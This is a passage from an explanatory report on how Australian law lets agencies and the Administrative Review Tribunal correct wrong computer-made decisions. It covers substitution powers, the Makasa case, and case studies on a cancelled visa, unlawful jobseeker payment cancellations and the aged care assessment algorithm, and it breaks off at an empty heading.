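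Courts can also refuse a challenge to the original decision when the person has another adequate right of review, which may include an appeal to the ART. A substitution power is a poor reason to refuse, because the person can ask an official to use it but usually has no right to an answer.

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells agencies that want a new automation clause to consider whether a substituted decision is subject to merits review. It does not mention refusals to substitute, which are at least as likely to cause disputes. It also tells agencies to consider how substitution fits with any rule under which the official who substitutes must personally review other officials' decisions. For example, if an Act gives people a right to internal review by the Secretary, a Secretary who had personally replaced the computer's decision would be reviewing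 their own decision. The drafter could give the substitution power to a more junior official or let the person go straight to the ART. The note leaves these choices to the agency and is neither official policy nor legal advice, so agencies do not have to settle them before a bill reaches Parliament.

### What the agency can do while an appeal is pending

Once someone applies to the ART, section 31 of the ART Act stops the agency from altering the decision under review. "Alter" includes setting the decision aside and making another in its place, so the agency cannot use an ordinary substitution power. This applies even if the official now fully agrees with the applicant.

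There are two ways around it. One is for everyone to agree. The agency can alter the decision if the parties consent and the tribunal consents by order. Or the parties can sign written terms and ask the tribunal to make the decision itself, without a hearing, provided the terms are within its powers. If they sign during mediation or a similar process, each party has seven days to withdraw. Sparke Helmore's *FOI in the Administrative Review Tribunal*, a law firm's guide to information disputes, treats the signed agreement as the consent route.

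The other way is *remittal*, in which the tribunal sends the decision back and asks the agency to reconsider it. The agency must affirm, vary or replace the decision within a period the tribunal sets. If it does none of these in time, the Act treats it as having affirmed the decision. The appeal then resumes, and if the agency has made a new decision, the tribunal reviews that one. The person can withdraw if they are happy with the result, or continue without filing again if they got only part of what they wanted.

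Remittal can also help an agency that has no substitution power or whose power has expired. The ART Act requires the agency to reconsider the decision and allows it to replace it, whether or not the decision was "incorrect" or a program malfunctioned. For example, if a company appeals on day 20 against a program's decision under the Therapeutic Goods Act, the appeal does not pause the 60-day period in section 7C, which may expire while the parties talk. The Secretary could still replace the decision on remittal. The functus officio doctrine should not prevent this, because an Act expressly requires the second decision.

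If the man had applied on 25 March, both routes would work for him, and he would readily sign terms for $469.23 with arrears. The routes would work less well for an agency that discovered during the woman's appeal that the rate she was challenging was already too high. She would not consent to a cut, so the agency would have to ask for remittal or argue its case to the tribunal.

Section 495B of the Migration Act may be an exception. The power it gives the Minister has effect despite any other federal law, and the ART Act's general rules give way to a contrary intention in another Act. The Minister could therefore probably replace a visa refusal made by a malfunctioning program without waiting for the tribunal. This is sensible because the Minister can only change the decision in the applicant's favour.

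### After the tribunal has decided

An agency that loses in the tribunal cannot use a substitution power to restore the computer's result. When the tribunal varies or replaces a decision, section 108 treats the outcome as the agency's decision for most purposes. But a power to replace "a decision made by the operation of a computer program" does not apply to a tribunal member's decision.

*Makasa* supports the same conclusion from a different starting point. The decision stopped the Minister from cancelling a visa again after the tribunal had reversed the first cancellation. All five judges were sure enough to dismiss the Minister's appeal at the end of the hearing and give their reasons later.

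The judges were applying the old tribunal's Act, which Parliament has since repealed, but the change should make little difference. A table in the law firm Hall & Wilcox's *Decision-making powers in the Administrative Review Tribunal* matches sections 105 and 108 of the new Act to the two provisions the High Court set out. Both Acts let the tribunal replace an agency's decision, and both treat the replacement as the agency's own.

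The case also involved a separate power, particular to migration law, that let the Minister override the tribunal in the national interest. Only the Minister could exercise it, and only in person. This made it harder to argue that the general power could also be used to override the tribunal. Most benefits Acts have no such override, which suggests that Parliament meant the tribunal to have the final say on the facts. An agency might argue instead that the absence of an override leaves more room for its general powers, but that inference is no stronger.

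*Makasa* also concerned a second decision on the same facts. If the tribunal fixes the woman's rate at $469.23 and she gets a better-paid job in September, the agency can make a new decision from September. It can't make a new decision just because it has reread the March payslip and still thinks the tribunal was wrong. It can instead appeal to the Federal Court on a question of law. In some cases, it can also ask the President to refer the matter to the guidance and appeals panel, a more senior form of the tribunal, if the tribunal's decision may contain a material error of fact or law. It normally has 28 days from the tribunal's reasons to ask. The tribunal cannot simply start again, because it is functus officio (its power to decide has ended) once it has made its decision on a review, according to the Administrative Review Tribunal's *Handbook ART Legal Procedure Chapter 4* (2025).

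The hardest case is when the tribunal affirms the computer's decision. The original decision then stays in force and is still computer-made, so a substitution power seems to cover it. Suppose the man loses because nobody produced his payslip, and he finds it a month later. An official who then raised his rate would be correcting a real error and harming nobody. But if the official used the same power to reduce a rate the tribunal had just upheld, the objection in *Makasa* would apply almost as strongly. There is also a technical risk, because section 31 bars changes "after an application is made" without stating when the bar ends. It probably ends when the case does, since the exceptions all assume a case is under way, but a cautious official would get advice first.

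### Own-initiative review in social security

Social security law has no dedicated substitution power and does not need one, because section 126 of the *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* already allows the Secretary to review decisions without an application. Because this *own-initiative review* is part of the ordinary appeals system, it avoids several of the problems above.

The Secretary needs only "sufficient reason" to begin a review, and need not prove that a program made the decision or that it was acting under a valid arrangement. If an official corrects the man's rate and gets the sum wrong, the Secretary can review that decision too, whereas a power limited to computer-made decisions can probably be used only once. The outcome is also an internal review decision, which a claimant can normally take to the ART, so a drafter does not have to add a note explaining where substituted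 decisions can be reviewed.

In most areas, nobody can apply to the Administrative Review Tribunal (ART) for review of a decision that the ART has itself substituted, but the ART Act provides a second review for many social services decisions.

Section 126 does not oblige the Secretary to look for errors, so an unnoticed mistake stays in place, as it would under any other Act. An official who wanted to use it during an ART case would also have to check whether social security law displaces the bar in section 31. But where an Act already has a broad power like this, adding a narrower one for computers could do harm, because someone might argue that Parliament meant the narrower power's conditions to govern every computer-made decision.

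### The 2026 Bill

The Administrative and Judicial Review Legislation Amendment Bill 2026, which the House of Representatives was debating in August, would change how the ART works. None of the measures that its supporters and critics describe would create or remove a substitution power, change which computer-made decisions people can appeal, or lift the bar on altering a decision during an appeal.

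Registrars, who currently handle administrative matters, could gain the power to dismiss an application that has no reasonable prospects of success. The Asylum Seeker Resource Centre's *Submission to Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Committee* (2026) objects that this is a judgement on the merits, and that people may lose before they have found a lawyer who can explain their case. A dismissal would leave the computer's decision in force without a tribunal ruling on whether it was right, so *Makasa* would be a weak objection to substitution. Officials should not treat the dismissal as proof that the program was correct.

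In migration cases, tribunal members could give their reasons aloud and write them down only on request. The applicant would have 14 days to ask and the tribunal 14 days to respond, while the 35-day limit for going to court ran from the oral decision. If both took the full 14 days, the applicant would have one week left to read the reasons and find a legal error.

Taylor (2026), in *Law Council of Australia notes equity issues in ART reform bill*, reported that the Law Council was concerned about the removal of the tribunal's ability to reconsider its own decisions. Without that ability, there would be one fewer way to correct a computer's mistake if the tribunal repeated it.

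The most relevant proposal is an amendment that Wallace said the Coalition would move in the Senate. It would call for the government to consider a quick way to correct "clear and objectively identifiable" errors in migration decisions without a full merits review. Such a process would be a broader version of section 495B, since it could cover a wrongly typed date as well as a malfunction. But the amendment itself would not give any official the power to make these corrections. A separate private member's bill goes further. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, Kate Chaney MP describes a single standard for the whole of government, with "a fast, genuine right to review". The bill was introduced on 7 September, but bills from independent members seldom become law.

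### Which route suits which error

| | Substitution | Review by the ART |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | An official; the affected person can only ask | The affected person, or an organisation whose purposes cover the matter |
| Cost to the person | Usually none | Possibly a fee, as well as time and any legal help |
| Independence | The agency corrects its own decision | A tribunal outside the agency decides |
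| Many cases at once | Possible if the agency can identify them | Generally one application at a time |

Substitution is better than an appeal for the man's case because nobody disputes the payslip, and an official can finish the calculation in minutes. An appeal would add to the tribunal's caseload. According to Wallace, the tribunal had more than 131,000 cases on hand at the end of May 2026, about twice as many as five years earlier.

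The woman has more reason to go to the tribunal, because she disagrees with the agency about what the document shows. An appeal also gives her access to evidence. Within 28 days of hearing about the application, the agency must hand over a statement of reasons and every relevant document it holds. Freedom of information law may give her less. Ng describes a 2015 case in which the old tribunal accepted that the Australian Electoral Commission's source code was a trade secret, which let the Commission withhold it. The tribunal might well decide that source code is irrelevant to a dispute over one payslip, but it would be hard to call the record of what an officer typed irrelevant.

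Appeals are a poor way to correct a fault that affects thousands of people. If a program had made 36,500 wrong decisions and everyone affected appealed, the tribunal's caseload would grow by more than a quarter. But most would not appeal, and the wrong decisions about them would stand. The tribunal can issue a *guidance decision* on an important issue, and its members must generally consider that decision in similar cases, but this helps only people who apply for review.

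Substitution and merits review work best together when one person's appeal exposes a fault in the code. Section 31 prevents the agency from altering the decision under appeal without the tribunal's involvement, but it does not cover decisions about people who never appealed. If the Act has a substitution power and its time limit has not passed, an official can start correcting the other 36,499 decisions while the appeal is still running.

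## Whether the powers are used, and how to test it

It is hard to find out whether officials ever use their substitution powers, because federal agencies do not seem to publish regular counts of the computer-made decisions they have replaced. The clearest figure available is a count of zero from one department.

Two investigations in 2025 give a better idea of what happens after a computer makes an error. In both, the agency eventually corrected the error in a way that a count of substitutions would miss.

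### The published count

In 2021 someone asked the Department of Home Affairs, under freedom of information law, how often the Minister had used section 495B of the Migration Act to replace a computer's decision. The department's *FOI Request* reports that the Minister had not done so since the start of 2010. The department had also issued none of the certificates that section 495B requires, so the Minister could never have used the power.

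This was despite the large number of computer-made decisions. The department's table lists about 33.6 million automatic visa grants from 2010–11 to 2020–21, or roughly 60 per cent of the 56.5 million applications it finalised in the visa classes listed. Computers granted nearly all Electronic Travel Authorities, which are short-stay visas for low-risk visitors, but no more than 9 per cent of the main student visas in any year.

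The department explained that its systems "can only issue grant decisions", so no decision could be more favourable than the computer's. This is mostly convincing, because if a program can only grant applications, a person has to make every refusal, and the applicants most likely to want a correction never receive a computer's decision. The explanation is incomplete, since a program could grant a shorter stay than it should have, and a longer one would be more favourable. But it accounts for the zero count better than neglect does.

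Some of the 33.6 million visas may have gone to people who did not qualify. Section 495B cannot be used to correct those decisions, because the new decision would be worse for the visa holder. The figure of zero therefore does not indicate how often the programs were wrong.

The Department of Home Affairs also reported zero uses of the substitution power in the Australian Citizenship Act. It did not use computers to make citizenship decisions, so it had none to correct and was not neglecting the power.

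Both figures end in July 2021, and the department's use of computers may have changed since. iTnews' *Gov asked to explain automated decision plans in migration, biosecurity* describes a Senate committee asking a later minister, Clare O'Neil, for assurances that a program would not completely automate discretionary decisions. If programs begin to refuse people, the department's explanation for its figure of zero will no longer apply.

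Comparable figures for the health, veterans', therapeutic goods and agriculture powers are hard to find. These powers may still have been used, since a substitution could appear as background in a tribunal's reasons, or in an answer to a senator's question, without anyone adding it to a total.

### How Mr D lost his visa

Mr D, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman calls him, is a foreign citizen who lives in Australia with his wife and two children. He applied for a protection visa, the department refused it, and he appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, the ART's predecessor. He held a Bridging Visa A, which let him stay and work while the government settled his application.

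The tribunal assigned Mr D's appeal to its General Division and his family's to its Migration and Refugee Division. It refused his request for a joint hearing. The General Division then set aside the department's refusal and sent his application back for a new decision. Three months later, the Migration and Refugee Division sent back his wife's application as well. It said it had no jurisdiction over Mr D's application because the General Division had already dealt with it.

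The department recorded both results, but for the later one it recorded only that the division had no jurisdiction to review Mr D's application, without the reason. That entry triggered an automatic process. In October 2023 the system ended his bridging visa under a rule for people who had not made a lawful appeal, although he had made one and won it.

His lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision and asked for a new bridging visa. The department told Mr D to apply for one. When he did, it rejected the application as invalid, saying he had no undecided application for a longer-term visa. This was wrong, because the tribunal had just sent his longer-term visa application back to the department to decide.

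He applied again, and this time the department rejected the application because nobody had revoked or set aside the cancellation of his old visa. The Commonwealth Ombudsman accepted that this reason was factually correct but called it unreasonable. The department itself should have revoked the cancellation, and it already held all the information it needed to see why.

By then Mr D's employer had suspended him because he had no visa, and the family had no income. He and his wife both told the department this. The department answered his complaints by saying that a decision "cannot be reviewed" once made, and that he should stop complaining about the matter.

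Mr D lodged a third application, and the department granted it. His family had gone without its only income for over two months. The department's feedback unit wrote that his visa status "has been corrected" and that it trusted this resolved the matter. The department did not apologise at that point or tell him about the government scheme that compensates people for defective administration.

The department agreed to all six of the Commonwealth Ombudsman's recommendations. They included apologies for the cancellation and for both rejections, advice on how to claim compensation, and better procedures for recording tribunal results. The department also agreed to review why the correction had taken over two months.

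### Whether a substitution power could have helped him

Section 495B was probably not available. The new decision would have been more favourable, but the program seems to have done what it was built to do with the record it received. Nobody could properly have certified that it was not functioning correctly unless its failure to check the tribunal's reasons counted as a malfunction. Even if someone had certified this, the Minister would have had no duty to consider the case.

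It is also unclear whether a computer made a "decision" here in the sense that section 495B requires. The arrangement for using programs has to fall within what the Migration Act calls the designated migration law. *DIBP administrative decisions by computer* (Levingston, 2014) quotes the definition, which covers several subdivisions, mainly on applying for and granting visas, and any other provisions the Minister adds by legislative instrument. The Minister would probably have needed to add the rule that ended Mr D's visa.

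The Commonwealth Ombudsman described the cancellation as an unlawful decision made by an automated process, but the department, in its response, referred to an error that led to the visa "ceasing". The difference matters because if a visa ends under the regulations as soon as a certain event occurs, there may be no decision to replace. If the event never occurred, the visa arguably never ended and the department only had to correct its records.

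Either way, the department had a way to correct the mistake quickly. If there was a decision, it rested on a legal condition that Mr D's case did not meet, which looks like a jurisdictional error. The High Court of Australia held in *Bhardwaj* that an agency can treat such a decision as no decision. Departmental policy seems to have allowed for this. According to an extract in AHC Lawyers' *Ask Department to Reverse Decision*, officers generally cannot remake a visa decision, but they may revisit one in certain circumstances where a court would find jurisdictional error. The reply to Mr D's complaints included the general rule but not the exception.

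A power to replace any "incorrect" decision would have spared officers that legal analysis, if it covered the cancellation, but it might still have made little difference to him. To correct the error, someone had to compare the entry in the system with the tribunal's decision, which the lawyer had sent at the start. On the facts published, the most likely reason for the delay is that officers checked each request against the faulty record instead of checking whether the record was right. Requiring a new application each time made this worse, because officers then considered whether the application was valid and did not examine the cancellation.

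The way the case ended also affects any count of corrections. In its statistics, the department would presumably count Mr D's third application as a bridging visa granted, not as a substitution or even an error.

### 985 cancellations that nobody questioned

Mr D knew that something had gone wrong and kept saying so. Jobseekers who lost their income support between 2022 and 2024 were much less likely to notice the error in their cases, because the error was that nobody had taken a required legal step.

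Many jobseekers have to apply for jobs and attend appointments in return for their payments. The Targeted Compliance Framework, a largely automated system of demerits and penalties, enforces these requirements. When someone near the end of the penalty scale missed a requirement, an officer at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the officer thought not, they recorded the failure, and the computer immediately cancelled the person's payment.

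Until April 2022, the Act said the Secretary "must" impose the penalty if there was no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so someone also had to consider whether cancelling the payment was appropriate. For example, a person who missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon might have no good excuse and still not deserve to lose the payment. But nobody changed the computer system, which kept cancelling payments as soon as officers recorded a failure.

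The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) traces the mistake to the drafting of the amendment. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) believed the new wording would support its existing practice. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers knew how the automated process worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the amendment. Services Australia asked DEWR about the removal of "must", then accepted that it did not need to change anything.

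The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports 985 unlawful cancellations of income support, affecting 964 people. With each cancellation, the person lost four weeks of income support and had to reapply to get it back. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those affected but 16 per cent of the people using the employment program.

Both agencies had quality checks. Services Australia's checking system was meant to identify decisions that the legislation did not support, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman thought it was unlikely to have caught this error because staff assumed that the automated cancellations were lawful. Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023, while advising DEWR on something else.

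DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on 4 July, almost 10 months after the warning. After that, another 45 people automatically lost their payments under a related section, where DEWR did not pause cancellations until 24 September.

Throughout this period, the Secretary had a broad power of own-initiative review under section 126 of the same Act. That power made no difference for the first 17 months because nobody who could use it thought there was anything to correct. An extra power to replace "incorrect" computer decisions would have gone unused for the same reason.

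DEWR eventually offered compensation as its remedy. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended 651 payments, and 604 people had received a total of $872,963.80, an average of about $1,445. A count of substituted decisions would miss all 604 payments. DEWR paid only where it concluded that the person would have kept the benefit if someone had considered the case properly. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this approach unfair, partly because people who disagreed, or had lost more than the benefit itself, had to produce evidence about events up to three years old.

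DEWR said in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* that during 2026 it would remove automated decision-making "where required by law". The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) reports that the government set aside $44 million for this and related repairs, largely to pay for human decision-makers.

### Why a power can fall idle

The two investigations show several ways an error can fail to reach anyone with authority to correct it. They did not study substitution powers, so they cannot prove why officials do or do not use them.

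People often do not know that a computer decided their case, so they have no reason to suggest that it made a mistake. In the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, a summary of its public consultation, 13 of 20 survey respondents knew that agencies used automated systems to make decisions and six did not. Twenty people are too few to represent the country. They also chose to answer a survey on this subject, so awareness among the general public is probably lower.

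A letter can leave someone just as uninformed about the reasons. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined a letter template that Services Australia used when it cancelled a payment. The template stated, without further explanation, that the person had no reasonable excuse, and it put the information about review in small print at the end. The agency relied on a phone call to explain the rest, but in one of the four recorded investigations that the Ombudsman's staff viewed, the officer did not offer the jobseeker a review.

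Staff may also trust what the system shows them. An officer who opens a file and sees "no jurisdiction" has little reason to doubt it, and one who reopened every tribunal ruling would get through very few files. But an officer should surely stop and check when a lawyer sends in a tribunal decision that contradicts the file.

Staff sometimes doubt a decision but lack the power to act on their doubts. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* describes how aged care assessors lost their ability to override the Integrated Assessment Tool, which classifies people's home-care needs.

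DEWR and Services Australia had not made anyone clearly responsible for checking the system itself. Their training and file reviews focused on whether people were making good decisions. DEWR tested its software against its own business rules before each release, but it could not show the Commonwealth Ombudsman that these tests compared the system with the Act. Because the business rules did not reflect the 2022 amendment, a system could pass every test and still act unlawfully. The Ombudsman advises agencies to keep monitoring whether automated decisions are legal and accurate after a system starts, which only works if a named person has that task.

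Finally, a request for correction may go to a complaints team. Mr D's did, and the team replied as if he wanted a second opinion. Services Australia had a standard letter for complaints about the private companies that supervise jobseekers. It thanked people for their "feedback" and suggested that they contact the relevant organisation, without naming it. A complaints officer can apologise and explain, but usually has no delegated authority to make a new decision. Unless the team knows that a substitution power exists and who holds it, even a clear report of an error may get a reply but no correction.

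### When a low count is harmless

A low count may just mean that the program makes very few mistakes, particularly if it only applies a formula to reliable data. The agency may also have limited the program to decisions that favour the applicant, as Home Affairs did with visas. This limit is arguably a better safeguard than a substitution power, at least for applicants, because it prevents wrongful refusals by computer instead of repairing them.

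Officials may also be correcting many errors in other ways. Where an agency can review its own decisions, staff may use that familiar power instead of the one written for computer-made decisions. A person may apply again and succeed. Tribunals correct some errors, and an official may treat a seriously defective decision as void and decide again. None of this suggests that anyone has been left with a wrong decision, but a correction by another route can still be a bad one, as it was for Mr D, who went two months without income.

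A low number of complaints is weak evidence that decisions are correct. People who receive too much money seldom report it, and people who receive too little may not know. Asking them can uncover mistakes. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that employment companies had reported against jobseekers between April 2022 and July 2024, and overturned 27 per cent of them after speaking to the person. Later figures list medical conditions and confusion about the requirement as the most common reasons. These were human decisions, so the 27 per cent rate should not be applied to computer-made ones, but the files alone would not have revealed many of the mistakes.

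### An audit of 200,000 decisions

The number of substitutions means little without an estimate of the number of errors, which an agency can get by checking a random sample of decisions. Suppose a program made 200,000 benefit decisions last year. An auditor picks 1,000 of them at random, makes each decision again from the original documents, and finds that 30 were wrong. That suggests the program made about 6,000 wrong decisions that year.

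That is 3 per cent of the sample, which implies about 6,000 wrong decisions among the 200,000. The true number could be higher or lower, because a different sample could have found more or fewer errors. The usual formula for the margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the error rate and n is the sample size. Here it gives 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.06 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval therefore runs from 1.94 to 4.06 per cent, or roughly 3,900 to 8,100 wrong decisions.

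Now suppose the agency recorded 12 substitutions for decisions made that year. Officials would then have used the power for only 0.2 per cent of the estimated 6,000 errors. The uncertainty in the sample hardly matters, since the share would be 0.3 per cent if the number of errors were at the bottom of the interval and 0.15 per cent if it were at the top.

The auditor should check decisions against the Act, not the agency's business rules. An audit that compared the 985 jobseeker cancellations with the rules in the system could have passed them all. In some cases the auditor should also contact the person affected, because an incomplete record can still look consistent.

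Recording whether each error left the person with too little or too much money is also useful. If 18 of the 30 errors left people with too little, the estimate is 3,600 underpayments, but the interval of about 2,000 to 5,200 is proportionally wider than the one for all errors. An agency that wants precise figures for separate groups needs a larger sample. Halving a margin of error requires checking about four times as many files.

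Random samples are also poor at finding rare faults. If a coding error affected 200 of the 200,000 decisions, a sample of 1,000 would contain one of them on average and would have about a 37 per cent chance of containing none. The agency would need targeted checks as well, such as testing every rule that Parliament has recently amended.

Auditors already do comparable work elsewhere. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* examined whether an automated United States program had correctly granted benefits to veterans' survivors from September 2023 to August 2024, and questioned $2,727,764 in costs. Task & Purpose (2026) described one claim in which the program took two days to approve $22,692 that the family should not have received. An agency that relied on complaints would probably never have learned of this error.

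### What to count before calling the power unused

Twelve substitutions and 6,000 errors do not show that officials left 5,988 people with the wrong decision. Before drawing that conclusion, the auditor should look for corrections under other names:

| Other correction | Where the auditor might find it |
|---|---|
| Internal review, including reviews the agency started itself | Review database |
| Tribunal decisions, settlements and decisions the tribunal sent back | Litigation records |
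| A new application that succeeded after a wrongful refusal | Later applications by the same person |
| A decision that an official treated as void and made again | Legal advice and notes on the file |
| A data correction that led the program to calculate a new result | System logs |
| Compensation, back payments and debt waivers | Finance records |

Adding up the totals for complaints, reviews and compensation payments would give a misleading count of how many incorrect computer-made decisions were replaced. Some reviews correct human decisions, and others change a decision that was not wrong. One error may also be counted three times, as a complaint, a review and a payment. Compensation should be counted separately because it can repay someone for a loss without replacing the original decision.

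A more reliable method is to check what happened to each of the 30 wrong decisions in the sample. If officials had already corrected 21 of them by some route, the remaining nine would imply about 1,800 uncorrected errors among the 200,000 decisions. With so few files, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 800 to 3,400. The power would still look little used, but the estimate of uncorrected errors would be less than a third of the one based on the 12 substitutions.

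The auditor should then check whether an official could have used the power for those nine. Some may be outside a time limit, and others may involve a wrong input when the Act covers only malfunctions. If the power covered none of them, the Act is at fault. If it covered all nine, the auditor can ask who knew about each error, when they knew, and whether they could reach an official who could correct it.

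## Aged care assessments in 2025 and 2026: a system without an override

In home care for older Australians, the law is the main obstacle to correcting a computer's result. Since 1 November 2025, algorithms have determined how much government-funded help a person can get at home and how soon. A trained assessor who has met the person and thinks the result is clinically wrong has no power to change it.

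The *Aged Care Act 2024* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025) contains a power to replace automated decisions that are not correct. It probably doesn't help here, because the rules often require the result the assessor objects to. The Senate has passed a bill to restore human judgement, and the government has responded with a narrower scheme. Nobody has yet measured how often the algorithms get people's needs wrong.

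### From an assessor's answers to a classification

Assessors use software called the *Integrated Assessment Tool* (IAT) to record an older person's health, mobility and circumstances during a visit or phone call. They can also use one or more of its 11 clinically validated tests. The tool dates from July 2024, according to SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026). It took on its present role in November 2025, when the government started Support at Home, a new home-care program.

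An algorithm uses the answers to work out the person's *classification*, which sets their funding. Officials described its steps in talking points that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) later released under freedom of information law. The algorithm first identifies what the person can and cannot do. It then accounts for how well the person's needs are already met, so two women who both need help to shower might get different results if one has a daughter who comes to help every morning. Finally, it accounts for "compounding factors", which make someone's situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities and help.

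The outcome may be one of eight ongoing Support at Home levels, the more basic Commonwealth Home Support Programme, or a finding that the person does not qualify for ongoing home support.

The department insists that the program is a "rules-based" algorithm, not artificial intelligence, according to Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care*. The federal auditor, the ANAO, uses the same term in *Aged care single assessment system*. The label is accurate because the program applies fixed rules, but it is a little misleading because no drafter decided how much each of the compounding factors should count. In one of the released emails, an official described these factors as "regression equations", which are formulas whose weights usually come from statistical patterns in past data.

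A separate algorithm sets the person's *priority category*. Once classified, the person usually also needs a place before care can start, so a priority that is too low delays their care, while a classification that is too low leaves them with too little of it. The Minister sets the method for working out how many places are available, which can depend on how much of the year's budget is left.

### Who legally makes the decision

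In dot points that two officials finalised on 14 October 2025, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing wrote that "assessment delegates" approve a person's access to services under section 65 of the Act and decide the classification under section 78. Critics usually say that the algorithm decides. The delegates are people who exercise the powers of the System Governor, the Act's name for the department's secretary, and they must follow the criteria, methods or procedures in the Aged Care Rules 2025.

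The delegate has almost nothing to decide, even though on this account a person makes the decision and the program only does the calculation. In its talking points, the department describes the criteria in section 81-10 of the Rules as "prescriptive" and says that a delegate cannot approve an ongoing home-support classification different from the IAT's.

The law on priority works similarly. The *Aged Care and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2025* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025), which became law six weeks before the new system began, replaced section 86(1). Under the new version, the System Governor "must establish a priority category" according to whatever criteria, methods or procedures the Rules prescribe.

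The Act also allows a program to make decisions outright. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's fact sheet *Aged care legislation* (2025) lists clearer legal authority for automation among that year's amendments. According to the department's *Guide to Aged Care Law*, the System Governor is responsible for what an automated program does and can "override" its decision if the decision "isn't correct". Although the guide uses the word "override", this is a power to substitute a new decision.

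The System Governor's power to replace a classification decision applies only if a program made the decision and the decision is not correct. If a delegate made it, there is no automated decision to replace. A classification that follows section 81-10 exactly is correct in the ordinary legal sense, however badly it suits the person.

The released documents support the first answer for classifications, at least when the system began. The department could change this by having a computer program make decisions under section 78, so anyone advising on a particular case should check the department's *Statement on automated administrative actions*. Section 583(6) of the Act requires the System Governor to publish this statement, with details of the automated arrangements and the provisions they relate to.

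The department's position has a weak point. On 19 October 2025 an official wrote that the Rules "spell out the first two layers" of the algorithm but do not specify the regression equations in the third. If a delegate must use the method in the Rules, an older person could argue that a classification based on those equations did not follow the prescribed method. The argument would fail if section 81-10 adopts the algorithm's output in some other way. If it succeeded, the classification would contain a legal error, which a court or a reviewer could act on without any new power. No court appears to have considered this argument.

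### How a result can follow the rules and still be wrong

Motor neurone disease destroys the nerves that control movement, and some people lose the ability to walk, speak or swallow within months. Suppose a man of 70 learns in March that he has it. At his assessment in April he can still dress himself and cook slowly, and his wife does the rest. The assessor records this accurately, and the algorithm gives him a low level of funding and an ordinary priority. The assessor has seen other people with the disease and expects him to need help with nearly everything by winter.

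The input, the code and the interpretation of the law are all correct, but the rule the program applied fits the man badly. A power to correct "incorrect" decisions would therefore probably not help him.

The government responded to this problem on 3 June 2026 by announcing a priority assessment pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the IAT had repeatedly failed to recognise how urgent their cases were (Liao, *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*). The Coalition's aged care spokesperson, Senator Anne Ruston, called the announcement a confession. The pathway helps the man of 70, but not people with other illnesses that progress just as fast.

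Other cases are harder to judge from outside. The person who started an online petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, has a partner with a brain tumour. The partner was on Level 3 of four under the old system and was reassessed at Level 3 of eight, with much less support. The couple can no longer afford the physiotherapy that keeps the partner standing. One family's account cannot establish that the new classification was clinically wrong. Somebody would have to examine the partner to find out, because checking the calculation would show only that the program had followed its rules.

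There is also a statistical reason to expect some poor results. Each of the 11 tests is validated, but their error rates compound when an assessor uses them together, as Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* points out. In an invented example, if each test were right 95 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only about 57 per cent of people (0.95 to the power of 11). The real effect should be smaller, because assessors do not give everyone all 11 tests and many errors would be too slight to move a person from one level to another. Still, validating each test separately doesn't show that a classification based on several of them is accurate.

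Recording mistakes are much easier to fix. If an assessor records that a woman walks unaided when she uses a frame, a delegate can ask for a correction within 42 days of the decision. But if the assessor recorded everything accurately, there is nothing to correct. An assessor who is sure that a person needs more help therefore has an incentive to get it by exaggerating the person's difficulties. The department says it uses the algorithm's results to monitor and refine the system, so exaggerated answers would also distort the evidence it needs to find the algorithm's errors.

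### How the override disappeared

Liao reports that early departmental guidance had promised assessors an override. The software still had the function when the new system began. An assessor who used it had to give a reason, and the department relied on instructions to stop assessors using it for ongoing home support.

The released emails show that the last stage of this change took place in the second half of October 2025. Officials settled their "Dot points on override" on 14 October and were still commenting on a list of example scenarios on 19 and 20 October. The department withheld most of that discussion, partly on grounds of legal privilege, so outsiders cannot check its assurance to assessors that it was acting on "clear legal guidance".

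The department planned to release a new version of the assessment manual on 31 October, the day before the system started. The manual allowed an override only for recommendations of short-term pathways (such as restorative care, end-of-life care and transition care) and of residential care where the assessor was not also recommending ongoing home support. Assessors were not to use it to move someone between ongoing home-support levels, for example from level 3 to level 4. The department called this a clarification, but it was a large change at very short notice for assessors who had expected to use clinical judgement.

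According to Liao, it emerged at a Senate estimates hearing, where senators question officials, that nobody had consulted providers or consumer advocates before removing the override. The petition says the department told the Aged Care Minister, Sam Rae, three days before the system started that assessors would have no power to override the algorithm.

The department also told assessment organisations that it would monitor the override function for unauthorised use from 1 November. It would raise any misuse through contract management, though it promised to be "supportive and educational" at first. These organisations depend on the department for their work. The ANAO notes that the department awarded them five-year contracts worth $1.5 billion in December 2024.

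Officials defended the change mainly on grounds of consistency and equity. They wanted people with similar characteristics and needs to receive the same funding, wherever they lived and whoever assessed them. This argument is serious because assessors differ, and an override might favour people with a persuasive family or a generous assessor. Funding is also limited, so a higher classification for one person leaves less money for others.

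But treating similar people alike is fair only if the algorithm measures the similarities that matter. If it doesn't account for how fast a disease is progressing, it will consistently underfund people with fast-moving diseases. The department expected assessors to deal with some differences through their choice of tests. In a prepared answer, it wrote that assessors could not override the result for First Nations people and suggested they consider culturally appropriate tests within the IAT.

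The department also relied on section 81-10, which left delegates no room to choose a different level. That explains why a delegate had to accept the result, but not why the Rules, which the Minister makes, left no room for clinical judgement.

### What the 2023 trial could support

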